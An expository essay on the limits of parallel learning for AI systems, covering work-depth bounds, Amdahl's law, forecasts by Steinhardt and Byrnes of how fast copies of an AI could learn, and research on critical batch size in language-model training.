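# How far parallel learning can shorten the time an AI system needs to become capable

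## Serial time, total work and chains of prerequisites

Parallel learning means training one AI system on experience that many copies of it, or many processors, gather at the same time. Developers routinely train large language models on thousands of chips at once, and a game-playing program can play thousands of games simultaneously. People cannot learn this way, so a surgeon needs thirty years to gain thirty years of experience. Forecasters disagree about whether an AI system with enough copies could learn as much in weeks. The answer depends largely on how much of the learning has to wait for earlier learning.

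Serial time, or wall-clock time, is the elapsed time from the start of learning to a given level of ability. Work is the total learning effort, summed over all learners. If 100 copies study for an hour each, the work is 100 hours and the serial time is one hour. Speedup is the serial time with one learner divided by the serial time with many. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before.

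Suppose learning some ability takes 10,000 one-hour lessons. Many of the lessons have prerequisites, meaning knowledge or skill a learner must already have, and the longest chain of prerequisites is 500 lessons long. The work W is then 10,000 hours and the serial depth D is 500 hours. How long do p learners need?

### The work-depth bounds

Computer scientists have already worked out how far parallelism can shorten a program's running time. *The Work-Span Cost Model* (Westrick, 2025) draws a computation as a graph, with a point for every instruction and an arrow wherever one instruction has to wait for another. The same argument applies if the points are lessons instead of instructions.

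The time needed has two lower limits. The p learners need at least W/p hours, because they can do no better than share the work evenly. They also need at least D hours, however many of them there are, because they can complete at most one lesson an hour in the longest chain.

The upper limit comes from a simple rule: no learner sits idle while a lesson is open to them. Under this rule there are only two sorts of hour. In some hours every learner is busy, and there can be at most W/p of those before the lessons run out. In the rest somebody is idle, which means that every open lesson is already under way, so the longest remaining chain gets one lesson shorter; there can be at most D of those. Put together, the serial time T satisfies

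max(W/p, D) ≤ T ≤ W/p + D

One learner needs 10,000 hours to do all the work (W), and the longest chain of prerequisites takes 500 hours (D). With 100 learners (p), W/p is 100 hours, so they finish in 500 to 600 hours. No number of learners can finish in under 500 hours, so the speedup never exceeds W/D, which is 20.

Brent had proved a slightly tighter upper limit of D + (W − D)/p, or 595 hours for 100 learners, in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (1974). His proof sorts the steps into stages (here 500 of them) and works through the stages in order. A stage of s lessons takes s/p hours, rounded up, and the rounding adds just under an hour per stage at most. A curriculum takes exactly 595 hours if 95 stages hold 101 lessons each, the other 405 hold one each, and every stage requires the whole of the previous stage. Each big stage then takes two hours because one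 lesson is left over after the first hour. If the same 10,000 lessons fall into 500 stages of 20, the 100 learners finish in 500 hours, and 80 of them are idle at any given moment.

| Learners | Shortest possible time (hours) | Brent's upper limit (hours) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,450 | 6.9 to 10 |
| 20 | 500 | 975 | 10.3 to 20 |
| 100 | 500 | 595 | 16.8 to 20 |
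| 1,000 | 500 | 510 | 19.6 to 20 |

Almost all of the gain arrives with the first hundred learners. The next nine hundred save at most 95 hours between them.

### Amdahl's law and the value of speed

The best-known limit of this sort is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions computers executed were housekeeping, or moving data around, and that this part seemed to be sequential. A dedicated machine might halve that share but would hardly cut it to a third of its original size. He therefore argued that parallel hardware could raise throughput by a factor of five to seven at most. If a fifth of a job has to run in sequence, the job will still take a fifth of its original time even if the rest takes none.

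His paper contained no equations. The formula students now learn, for instance from UMSL's *Moore's Law*, gives the speedup on N processors as 1/((1 − P) + P/N), where P is the share of the job that can run in parallel. As N grows, the speedup approaches 1/(1 − P). In the lesson example, the chain makes up 5% of the work, so P is 0.95. A hundred learners get a speedup of 16.8, and the ceiling is 20. These figures match Brent's because the formula amounts to taking the 500 chained lessons one at a time and then dividing the other 9,500 evenly among the learners.

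Amdahl's law assumes a job of fixed size, but the aim may be to learn more things rather than the same things sooner. In 500 hours, 1,000 learners could complete as many as 500,000 lessons, provided that no chain of prerequisites is longer than 500 lessons and enough lessons are available each hour to keep every learner busy. Justin Rattner of Intel notes more generally, in a caption to a 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, that on bigger problems the sequential part can shrink to a negligible share. Adding parallel learners can therefore increase how much is learned almost without limit, but it does not shorten the time needed to finish one long chain.

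Faster learners reduce the time the chain takes. Doubling the number of learners from 100 to 200 changes the range from 500–600 hours to 500–550, while keeping 100 learners but having each finish a lesson in half an hour lowers it to 250–300. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing improves by nearly as much.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) applies the same distinction to present-day machine learning and illustrates it with Sudoku. A solver can fill many blanks in an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard puzzle each blank depends on others. So even when one hard puzzle takes as much total computation as a pile of easy ones, extra processors help only with the easy ones. Liu and colleagues therefore want chip designers to work on low-latency processors as well as more parallel ones. Their theorems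 are about computing an answer rather than learning how to compute it, but they add two qualifications that seem to apply equally to learning. A problem can be serial in the worst case even if most instances that people meet are not, and an approximate answer that is good enough for use may be computable in parallel when the exact answer is not.

### What the bounds take for granted

Brent ignores the time that processors spend on communication. Applied to learning, this is a strong assumption, because it means that whatever one learner learns, all the others know immediately and without effort. If a hundred human students divide a course among themselves, each ends the term knowing one hundredth of it. AI copies come closer to the ideal, since a computer can duplicate a trained network as a file. But combining a hundred networks that have each learned something different is harder than duplicating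 one, and the bounds include no extra time for it.

If the learners need just fifteen minutes to share what they know after each of the 500 stages, the shortest possible time rises from 500 to 625 hours and the maximum speedup falls from 20 to 16. The time needed for sharing can also grow with the number of learners, and then adding more of them eventually slows the project down. Amdahl estimated that two processors with a shared memory would perform about 1.8 times as well as one, because they would sometimes interfere with each other.

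The bounds also take the chain of prerequisites as given, but in real curricula it is partly a matter of choice. *Curricular Complexity Versus Quality of Computer Science Programs* (Heileman, Free and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two American computer science degree plans. In one, the longest path of prerequisites through Calculus I contains eight courses, which leaves no slack in an eight-term plan, and a student who fails Calculus I cannot take 22 other courses. In the other, the longest path through Calculus I contains five courses, and failing it blocks seven others.

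In a study of 60 departments, the higher-ranked ones tended to have less tangled curricula. The study offers several possible explanations, including that better-prepared students can fill the gaps themselves when a formal prerequisite is missing. If so, students can learn later material without many of its prerequisites, though with more effort. A better design might shorten the longest chain of prerequisites that a forecaster measures in one curriculum or training method.

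### Learning curves, and experience chosen in advance

The lesson example treats ability as something a learner has or lacks. In practice ability improves by degrees, and a learning curve plots the improvement against experience. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define it for machine learning as performance on new, unseen cases against the number of training examples. A common shape is the power law, in which

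error ≈ floor + A × n^(−α)

where n is the amount of experience, A is a constant and the floor is whatever error no amount of experience removes. The exponent α sets the price of progress. With α = 1, halving the error above the floor takes twice the experience; with α = 1/2 it takes four times as much. At α = 0.1 it takes 1,024 times as much. Viering and Loog find that many curves fit a power law or an exponential, but also that no single model covers them all, and that some learners get worse with more data.

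Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, derives the power law from a few simple assumptions. Situations occur at random, the learner masters each one on first meeting it, and the error is the chance that the next situation is new. If all situations are equally common, the error falls exponentially. If their frequencies fall as a power of their rank, so that a few are common and many are rare, the error follows a power law. For example, α is 1/2 when the k-th most common situation has a frequency proportional to 1/k². Later experience teaches less because most of it repeats situations the learner has met.

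Parallel learning works perfectly in Novikov's model because each encounter is independent of the rest. If 100 learners pool an hour of experience each, they cover as much as one learner does in 100 hours. But the model contains no prerequisites, and Novikov lists the transfer of skills among the things it leaves out. He also shows that quite different mechanisms produce curves of the same shape. A smooth power law is therefore poor evidence about serial depth. It shows how much experience a level of ability took, but not how much of that experience could have been gained in parallel.

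N learners divide the time by N only if someone could have chosen the useful experience before any results came in, and only if pooling what they learn takes little time. Searching an unordered list of 1,023 names meets the first condition, because no look depends on any other. One searcher may have to read the whole list, which takes 1,023 steps, but 31 searchers can split it and finish in 33, the full 31-fold speedup.

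If the list is in alphabetical order, one searcher can find a name in at most 10 steps by repeatedly looking at the middle name and discarding the half that can't contain the target. Each step depends on the result of the one before. *On Parallel Searching* (Snir, 1985) showed that p processors that can read a list of n names simultaneously need on the order of log n / log p steps. A University of Delaware summary of parallel algorithms gives the number of steps as log(n + 1)/log(p + 1), so 31 searchers need two steps, a speedup of five.

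Searching a sorted list parallelises far worse than searching an unsorted one, but a lone searcher with a sorted list still beats 31 searchers with an unsorted one. A large speedup may only mean that the method was slow with one worker. Machine learning has a close counterpart in passive and active learning. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford) distinguishes a passive learner, which receives all its labelled examples at once, from an active learner, which picks examples as it goes. Novikov notes that, under favourable conditions, active choice turns a power-law curve into an exponential one, because each example removes a fixed share of the remaining uncertainty. The total work falls steeply, but a larger share of what remains has to be done in order.

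### How AI systems learn, and four kinds of dependence

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which turn an input into an output using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Gradient descent is the usual way of setting them. The training program runs the network on a batch of examples and measures the error. It then works out which direction to change each weight to reduce the error, and shifts all the weights slightly in those directions. Each such update of the weights is called a gradient step, and training takes a great many of them.

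Thousands of processors can split up the examples within a batch, but the steps must run one after another because each starts from the weights the previous one produced. Bigger batches give a more accurate direction for each step, but beyond a critical batch size, increasing them further saves little time. In the simplest mathematical case that Novikov describes, every step removes the same fraction of the remaining error. If that fraction is 1%, halving the error takes 69 steps, even when the direction is known exactly.

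Reinforcement learning trains a system with scores instead of correct answers. The system tries something, such as a move in a game or an edit to a program, and receives a number that rates the result, often only at the end of an episode (one complete attempt at the task). The training program then adjusts the weights to make choices that led to high scores more likely. It commonly does this by gradient steps, so the updates still form a chain, but the data now comes from the system's own behaviour.

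Four kinds of dependence account for most of the waiting in the cases that follow. One is that an update may need the result of the previous update, as with gradient steps. Similarly, ten cooks tasting a soup together may judge the next pinch of salt better than one cook would, but they still have to add it before they can taste the result.

A learner may need some skill before it can collect useful data. A tennis beginner who cannot return a serve never gets to practise a rally, and a thousand such beginners practising in parallel would only produce more failed returns. The same problem arises in reinforcement learning whenever a system cannot yet reach the situations it would learn from.

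A skill may depend on another skill, as when a child learns letters before words. Novikov cites an 1899 study of telegraph operators in which learners' progress seemed to stall for a while as they moved from hearing single letters to hearing words, and later from words to phrases.

Finally, an experience may take a fixed amount of time. A gardener who wants to know whether a new way of pruning gives more apples has to wait for the harvest. She can learn in parallel by trying twenty methods on twenty trees in the same year, but if next year's trial depends on this year's result, she needs two years. Thinking faster does not shorten the wait. If one of the 500 chained lessons were a growing season of 2,000 hours, the shortest possible time would rise from 500 hours to about 2,500, and taking the other 499 lessons at double speed would reduce it only to about 2,250.

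## Forecasts of how fast copies of an AI could learn

Steinhardt (2023), in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, forecast that by 2030 the copies of a single large language model would together be able to do about 2,500 human years of learning in a day. Two years earlier, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, had estimated that a machine that learns the way a brain does might get through 30 years of experience in 140 days. Steinhardt's figure depends on a great many copies being able to pool what they learn, while Byrnes's depends on one learner running about 80 times as fast as a person.

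### A million copies for a day

Steinhardt gets his figure by multiplying a million copies by one day each, which comes to 2,738 years, and rounding down. He estimates the number of copies in two ways.

One forecasting method starts from the hardware used for training. Training a language model takes far more computation than running it, so a company that has just trained one has enough chips to run many copies. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, and it uses 3.5 × 10¹¹ to process one token (a word or part of a word). The same computation could therefore have processed about 9 × 10¹¹ tokens. Steinhardt assumes that humans think at 380 words, or about 500 tokens, a minute. At that speed, processing 9 × 10¹¹ tokens would take a human roughly 3,400 years.

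For 2030 he expected training runs about 33,000 times as large. He assumes that developers split extra computation equally between bigger models and more data, so the years of thinking grow with the square root of the computation, or about 180-fold. GPT-3 was also four times larger than it should have been for its budget, which adds a factor of four, but a shortage of text reduces the growth factor to about 100. His estimate is 1.8 million years, with even odds that the true figure lies between 400,000 and 10 million. Multiplying his stated factors gives closer to 1.4 million, well within that range. To do 1.8 million years of thinking during a training run of 1.2 years would take 1.5 million copies working at human speed.

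The other estimate starts from the number of users. ChatGPT had 13 million daily users in January 2023, and Steinhardt guesses that each requested a few minutes' worth of text a day, for a total of about 50,000 person-days of text daily. With twenty times as many users, the total would reach a million person-days daily.

He also expects each copy to think about five times as fast as a person. *How much is 1.8 million years of work?* (rosehadshar, 2024) multiplies by this speed as well and gets about 13,500 years a day. On the hardware route, this counts the same chips twice, because chips that can run 1.5 million copies at human speed can run only 300,000 at five times human speed, so the total doesn't change. The company would need more than three times as many chips to reach 13,500 years a day. Even the lower figure is large, given that rosehadshar estimates that all the PhD students in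 the world together study for a little over 8,000 years a day.

Speed affects how long a single line of thought can get. Steinhardt notes that a company can make a model k² times faster by spreading its calculations over more chips, but this cuts total output by a factor of k. The table applies his numbers to chips that could run a million copies at human speed.

| Speed of each copy | Copies | Total experience in a day | Experience of any one copy |
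|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 1,000,000 | 2,738 years | 1 day |
| 5 times human speed | 200,000 | 2,738 years | 5 days |
| 125 times human speed | 1,600 | 548 years | 125 days |

None of these arrangements resembles one person studying for 2,500 years. If the million copies work at human speed and pool what they have learned every hour, they gain 114 years of experience between one pooling and the next, but they pool only 24 times a day. Their combined experience for the day is 2,738 years. A person who lived that long would have 24 million successive hours, and each could build on the one before.

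A reader of Steinhardt's post on the forum LessWrong made a related objection. The reader agreed that a language model learning from its users would learn a great deal, but doubted that "human-equivalent years" was a useful way to measure it. People who study for a long time look for gaps in their knowledge, connect things they had learned separately and follow one subject for years. The reader argued that the model does none of this, because it answers whatever users ask. Users also tend to ask about things they expect it to do well, so it gets little practice in its blind spots.

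Developers could partly answer this objection by letting the copies choose what to study, but adding copies doesn't increase the number of rounds in a day.

A commenter on rosehadshar's post raised two further doubts. A person has used about 10²⁴ operations by the age of 30, roughly a twentieth of what GPT-4 took to train, and learns languages and mathematics from far fewer examples. A copy may therefore learn less from a day of experience than a person does. The commenter also thought that serial thinking time might eventually limit learning, so that adding more copies would not help. The discussion ended after rosehadshar admitted to having little intuition about this and asked for examples of fields where it would happen.

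### Why copies can share what they learn

Steinhardt credits the idea of shared learning to the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who sets it out in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* Digital computers can run identical copies of a model on different machines. Each weight has the same role in every copy, so a change that one copy learns from its own data can be applied to all the others. Hinton contrasts this with learners that, like brains, come to rely on the quirks of their own hardware. They can pass on their knowledge only by having another learner imitate their outputs, which he describes as slow and painful.

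Thousands of identical agents, in Hinton's account, can look at thousands of different datasets and average their weight changes. If N copies start from the same weights w, and copy i computes the change gᵢ from its own data, every copy moves to

new w = w − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)/N

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. With equal amounts of data per copy, this is exactly the gradient step that one learner would take on a batch N times as large. So a thousand copies that share after every step have taken one well-informed step between them, where a lone learner with the same data could have taken a thousand rough ones. Steinhardt expects little waste from this, since batches of millions of tokens are already routine. If the copies take many steps before they share, their weights drift apart, and only experiment can show whether the average is still any good.

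Hinton argues that weight sharing lets chatbots learn thousands of times more than any one person. Much of what a chatbot knows about tax law does not depend on what it knows about Finnish grammar, so different copies can learn the two at the same time. But his claim is about how much chatbots can learn, and we can infer little from it about how soon a learner could reach the end of one long chain of prerequisites.

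The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, counts the ability to share knowledge across copies among the key advantages of future AI systems. He also infers from AI companies' efforts to build particular job skills into their models beforehand that the companies expect models to remain poor at learning on the job, an ability on which Steinhardt's forecast depends.

### Thirty years in 140 days

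Byrnes asked how long it would take to train a machine that uses the brain's learning algorithm. He assumed that this algorithm is fundamentally unlike today's neural networks, that people can understand it, and that someone eventually works out what it is. He did not claim that all these assumptions were true.

He started from a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra on when transformative AI might arrive. Cotra estimated that a brain does about 10²⁴ operations between birth and adulthood, or 10¹⁵ a second for 30 years. She called this span "30 subjective years", because a simulation running at ten times normal speed would complete it in three real years. AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play the strategy game StarCraft II, had used about 10²³ operations in 14 days. Ten times the computation at the same rate takes 140 days, so the learner would go through about 80 subjective seconds per real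 second.

Byrnes assumed the worst case, in which the experiences of separate copies cannot be combined. One learner would have to go through all 30 years in order, and the chips could only divide up the calculations needed for each moment. As he says, his estimate therefore holds only if the new algorithm is at least as easy to run in parallel as AlphaStar was. This condition is hard to meet because AlphaStar kept its chips busy partly by playing many games at once, which the worst case rules out.

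Communication between chips could also limit how fast the system learns. AI Impacts, a research group, compared brains with supercomputers by how fast they pass messages around a network, and its figures implied that the best machines of 2015 could not quite simulate a brain in real time. At that speed, training would take decades. Byrnes answered that most connections in a brain are short. If an adult brain were divided among 400 chips, each would cover a cube about 13.5 millimetres across, and most messages would stay on one chip. By his rough count, this cuts the traffic between chips about a thousandfold. He concluded that there was more than a 25% chance that training would add less than five years to the arrival of such a system.

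Byrnes considered one case in which faster chips would not help, where the learner has to spend tens of thousands of hours handling real objects with a robot body and talking to people. Even 20,000 hours, day and night, would take two years and three months. He thought this case very unlikely. He expected developers to teach the system mostly from books, videos and virtual environments, which they can run through at any speed, with a little real-world practice at the end.

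### The exchange between Byrnes and Gwern

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied that the speed of a single copy hardly matters, provided it is not absurdly slow. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, learned in hours because hundreds or thousands of copies played at the same time, each at a reasonable speed of perhaps a twentieth of a second per turn. Gwern added that harder and more varied tasks make larger batches useful, and that an AI system learning from text, images, video and many games at once could therefore use however much parallel hardware was available, even an enormous amount.

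Larger batches can also reduce the number of training steps. Gwern cited an image classifier that Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained in 3,000 gradient steps, each using the whole dataset. Training with the usual small batches took 117,000 steps. With unlimited hardware, the large-batch training might finish 39 times faster. This supports Gwern's argument that parallelism saves a lot of time, but the 3,000 steps still have to run one after another.

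Byrnes turned the disagreement into what he called the parallel-experiences question. He imagined ten copies of a model that resembles an eight-year-old's brain. For an hour, one reads a book about trucks, another watches a television programme about baking, a third builds a sandcastle in virtual reality, and the rest do other activities. He asked whether anyone could then combine the ten into a single model that had learned everything they learned and was no worse than if it had done the ten activities one after another.

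Byrnes was cautiously optimistic that copies of an AI could learn in parallel if they studied different enough subjects and merged and split again often enough. He placed himself between an imagined machine-learning engineer, who says the field has always done this, and an imagined biologist, who says it is impossible because brains never evolved to do it.

Gwern thought the biologist had assumed the conclusion. Animals cannot split and merge, or store their experiences for exact replay, so evolution had no use for a learning algorithm that allowed these things. Animals' failure to do them is therefore no evidence about whether their learning algorithms could support them. Gwern also argued that a learner gains from parallel experience even if nobody can merge the copies' weights. Someone about to enter a maze full of traps would be glad to watch as many other people as possible go first.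 Similarly, before acting again, an AI system could study what its copies had observed.

Byrnes agreed that parallel experience would be useful and do no harm, but he did not know how much time it would save. It might cut 30 subjective years to 15, 5 or 2. He said that some learning has to happen in order. For example, a student needs multiplication long before nonabelian cohomology, an advanced topic in pure mathematics. He added a note to his original post that training might be faster than his worst case.

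If all 30 years are work, the work-depth bounds imply that no number of copies can reduce them to 15 unless the longest chain of prerequisites takes at most 15 years. The table shows what each of Byrnes's possibilities requires, and how long the learning would take if every copy also ran at his estimated speed.

| Subjective years that remain | Longest possible chain, as a share of the 30 years | Elapsed time at Byrnes's speed |
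|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 140 days |
| 15 | 50% | 70 days |
| 5 | 17% | 23 days |
| 2 | 7% | 9 days |

Gwern's examples show that such savings occur in existing systems, but they don't show where a human education falls in this table. The mathematics example doesn't help much with that either. It shows that the chain of prerequisites has some length, but mathematicians spend most of their first 30 years on things other than the prerequisites for cohomology.

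### Whether inferences have to come in order

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023) argues more generally that learning has to happen in order. Its pseudonymous author, a computer scientist who had worked at Amazon and Google Brain, holds that a system must build its inferences one after another. The essay starts from Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame.

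Three frames probably do not contain enough information for that, and the author argues that even if they did, a learner could not extract it immediately. A map contains everything needed to find the shortest route through 200 cities, but finding the route can take an impossible amount of computation. Any discovery takes some minimum number of steps. If a system seems to skip some of them, either it already had the relevant knowledge or the number was not the minimum. What a learner can infer at each point in training depends on the concepts it already has, so it has to learn to multiply before it can learn to take powers.

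The argument makes it plausible that a minimum exists but does not show how large it is. The author concedes that the number of steps might be quite small, and that finding routes is not really the same sort of problem as learning physics. The argument also allows for shortcuts through other people's knowledge. Newton's discovery took a career, but students who know the required mathematics can now learn the result from a textbook in weeks because they do not have to repeat the search.

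A commenter raised AlphaZero as a counterexample, saying its learning was neither slow nor narrow. Given only the rules, it rediscovered some 400 years of chess theory and 2,000 years of Go theory in about an afternoon. The author replied that playing several million games is a lot of processing. Both can be right, since AlphaZero did a lot of processing in very little serial time. The example also shows that calendar time is a poor measure of serial depth, because a human player can fit only a few serious games into a day, and each new generation had to learn Go from the beginning before it could add anything.

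### Which claims can be tested

Neither forecaster seems to have replaced his figure since. Byrnes published a revised edition of his introduction to brain-like AI in 2026. His announcement, *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!*, lists the introduction's abstract among the things that have not changed. He still regards today's language models as quite different from the system he has in mind.

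Researchers can test several of the disputed claims on existing systems. Steinhardt's assumption that pooling a million copies' experience wastes little of it is a claim about batch size, so they can check it by training the same network with larger and larger batches and counting the steps it needs at each size. They can also run the parallel-experiences test on ordinary neural networks by training ten copies on a different subject each, merging them, and comparing the result with a single network trained on all ten subjects in turn. Success would support Steinhardt's forecast directly but Byrnes's only by analogy, because nobody yet has the algorithm Byrnes describes.

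Researchers can also measure a counterpart to Byrnes's choice between 15, 5 and 2 years. For a given training method, they can add parallel learners until the elapsed training time stops falling. The time still needed at that point is an upper limit on the serial time the task requires, since a better method might need less.

The 140-day figure can't be tested until someone finds the brain's algorithm. Steinhardt's figure of 2,500 years could be tested sooner if someone specified what a person should be able to do after a given number of years of study. To be testable, the claim that inferences must come in order must also specify a minimum time, because any training run, however short, is compatible with some minimum.

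## Batch size in language-model training

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Gradient steps must happen one after another because each uses the gradient (the slope of the loss) at the weights the previous step produced.

A bigger batch can still replace some of the steps. If a network takes ten short steps, each using a different handful of examples, and the slope hardly changes along the way, ten processors could instead compute all ten gradients at the starting point. One step ten times as long would then end in almost the same place. This fails if the slope changes a lot over that distance. Enlarging the batch also stops helping once the batch is big enough to estimate the slope accurately, because more examples barely change the estimate.

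### The gradient noise scale

*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) derives a formula for the batch size beyond which bigger batches stop helping. In the simplest case, a network with a single weight, let g be the true slope of the loss, averaged over all examples, and let h be the curvature, or how fast the slope changes as the weight moves. The slope on one random example varies around g with variance σ². Averaging over a batch of B independent examples reduces the variance to σ²/B.

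A gradient step moves the weight by the measured slope times a step size ε, which engineers call the learning rate. On average, the loss changes by

−εg² + ½ε²h(g² + σ²/B)

The first term is the gain from moving downhill, and the second is the cost of overshooting. Noise adds to the cost because random movement on a curved loss does more harm than good on average. The step size that lowers the loss most is

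ε = (1/h) / (1 + 𝓑/B), where 𝓑 = σ²/g²

and with this step size the loss falls by

(g²/2h) / (1 + 𝓑/B)

The quantity 𝓑 is the gradient noise scale. If the slope is 1 and single examples scatter around it with a standard deviation of 10, the noise scale is 100. A batch of one example then achieves about 1% of the greatest possible improvement per step, a batch of 100 achieves half of it, and a batch of 800 achieves 89%. Doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per step when the batch is well below the noise scale, but adds little progress for twice the computation when the batch is well above it.

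A real network has a slope for each of its millions or billions of weights. If G is the list of true slopes, Σ the table of their variances and covariances from example to example, and H the table of curvatures, the noise scale becomes

𝓑 = tr(HΣ) / (GᵀHG)

where tr means the sum along the table's diagonal. Curvatures are expensive to compute, so McCandlish and colleagues mostly used a simpler version, tr(Σ)/|G|², which is exact only if the loss curves equally in all directions. A training program that spreads a batch over many chips can estimate it almost for free. Noise makes a gradient longer on average, so the program compares the length of the gradient on each chip with the length of the average over all of them.

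### Trading examples for steps

At batch size B, the progress of one noiseless step takes 1 + 𝓑/B ordinary steps, which use B + 𝓑 examples. Suppose that reaching some level of loss would take Smin noiseless steps and that the noise scale stays constant. The number of steps S and the number of examples E are then

S = Smin × (1 + 𝓑/B)

E = Smin × (𝓑 + B)

The fewest examples that could suffice, Emin, is 𝓑 × Smin. Eliminating B gives the trade-off between the two:

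(S/Smin − 1)(E/Emin − 1) = 1

McCandlish and colleagues define the critical batch size as Emin/Smin, which in this derivation equals the noise scale.

| Batch size, as a multiple of the critical size | Steps, as a multiple of the minimum | Examples, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 9 | 1.125 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.125 | 9 |
| 64 | 1.016 | 65 |

At the critical batch size, a training run needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. Making the batch eight times larger cuts the number of steps by 44% but multiplies the number of examples by 4.5. Another eightfold increase cuts the remaining steps by only 10%.

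The formula for steps can also be written S = Smin + Emin/B. This has the same form as the work-depth limit W/p + D, where the minimum number of examples (Emin) corresponds to the work (W), the minimum number of steps (Smin) to the longest chain (D), and the batch size (B) to the number of learners (p). One difference is that surplus learners sat idle in the lesson example, whereas a training run with an oversized batch processes every example and gains almost nothing from most of them.

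### Tests on eight tasks

The derivation covers only the next step, assumes an ideal step size and treats the loss as a simple curve. To test whether it still works, McCandlish and colleagues trained networks on eight tasks at many batch sizes, searching for the best learning rate at each size. They recorded the steps and examples each run needed to reach set levels of performance, fitted the trade-off curve to the results, and compared the critical batch size from the fit with the simple noise scale. They measured only the noise scale for the full five-a-side version of the video game Dota 2, because they lacked the resources for the full comparison.

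| Task and unit | Critical batch size, early | Critical batch size, whole run | Noise scale, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits (images) | 20 | 200 | 900 |
| SVHN, house numbers (images) | 50 | 500 | 4,000 |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs (images) | 300 | 900 | 2,000 |
| ImageNet, photographs (images) | 1,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Variational autoencoder, generating house numbers (images) | 10 | 200 | 10 |
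| Billion Word, predicting text (tokens) | 700 | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Atari games (frames) | 100–1,000 | 400–8,000 | 1,000–20,000 |

The trade-off curve fitted most tasks well. The noise scale predicted the critical batch size only roughly. It was close for text, but eight times too high for the house-number classifier and twenty times too low for the autoencoder. Such rough predictions are still informative because the critical batch size ranged from tens of images to millions of frames in the one-on-one version of Dota 2.

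In every row the critical batch size grew during training. The noise scale may explain this. As the loss falls, the average slope gets smaller, while the slopes for individual examples vary about as much as before. Harder tasks also had larger noise scales, presumably because their examples have less in common.

Both patterns favour parallel learning. Larger useful batches let extra processors do part of the additional work that harder material requires, whereas they couldn't help if harder material only made the chain of steps longer. The noise scale for Dota 2 was about a thousand times that for Atari games, but training a Dota agent took less than a thousand times as many steps. McCandlish and colleagues therefore suggested that much of the extra computation needed for more powerful models might run in parallel.

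### How the critical batch size grows with data

The 2018 experiments used small language models of an older design. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained modern models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights on web text. They defined the critical batch size more strictly, as the point where a run needs 20% more steps than it would if steps fell in proportion to batch size. Such a run also uses 20% more examples than the minimum, which on the 2018 trade-off curve happens at a fifth of the 2018 critical batch size. The two definitions therefore give different sizes, but their growth rates can still be compared.

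When larger models trained on proportionally more text, the critical batch size rose. To find out whether the model or the text was responsible, Zhang and colleagues varied one at a time. With about 3 billion tokens of text, making the model eight times larger raised the critical batch size by only about 20%. With the model fixed at 302 million weights, it rose strongly as the text grew from 1.7 to 25 billion tokens. Their fit is

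critical batch size ∝ data^0.47

With 100 times the data, the critical batch size is about 8.7 times as large, so a run at that size still takes 11 to 12 times as many steps. Limits stricter or looser than 20% change the exponent slightly, and the number of steps grows by a factor of 11 to 13.

Unlimited hardware would not remove this growth. Zhang and colleagues fitted steps against batch size with a formula equivalent to S = Smin + Emin/B, so their fits also estimate Smin, the minimum number of steps at any batch size. The estimate is about 1,300 steps for the smallest model and 3,900 for the largest, which trained on 14 times as much text to reach a lower loss. By these estimates, the largest model's training could be more parallel, but its shortest possible run still took three times as many steps.

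Bergsma, Dey and colleagues at the chip company Cerebras also found, in *Power Lines* (2025), that the critical batch size depends on the amount of data, not on model size. This conflicts with part of the 2018 account, in which McCandlish and colleagues found that larger models reached higher noise scales after the same amount of text because their loss was lower. In the newer experiments, larger models also reached lower losses after the same amount of text, but the critical batch size hardly changed with model size. *The Design Space of Tri-Modal Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that learn to restore hidden tokens. In its experiments, the smallest safe number of steps grew more slowly than the amount of data and did not depend on model size.

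Bergsma and colleagues found that a larger batch can, up to a point, improve a model as well as reduce the number of training steps. This contradicts the trade-off curve, which predicts that a batch of one example is always the most efficient. When they trained a model with 610 million weights on a fixed amount of text, the loss was lowest, at 2.563, with a batch of 252 sequences. It was 2.579 with 63 sequences and 2.891 with 8,064.

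### A plateau during long runs

Zhang's exponent describes whole runs, but the critical batch size changes within a run. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured it directly at different points in the training of OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. At each point, they trained several branches from a saved copy of the model, each with a different batch size. Each branch trained on 2 billion tokens, with a learning rate proportional to the square root of its batch size. They defined the critical batch size as the largest whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss at every smaller batch size.

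The critical batch size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens. The versions of OLMo with 1 billion and 7 billion weights behaved alike. The noise scale was too low by several orders of magnitude, and for the larger model it did not follow the same trend. Merrill and colleagues point out that its derivation assumes plain gradient descent, whereas developers train language models with Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) therefore treats the noise scale as a useful intuition rather than an exact estimate.

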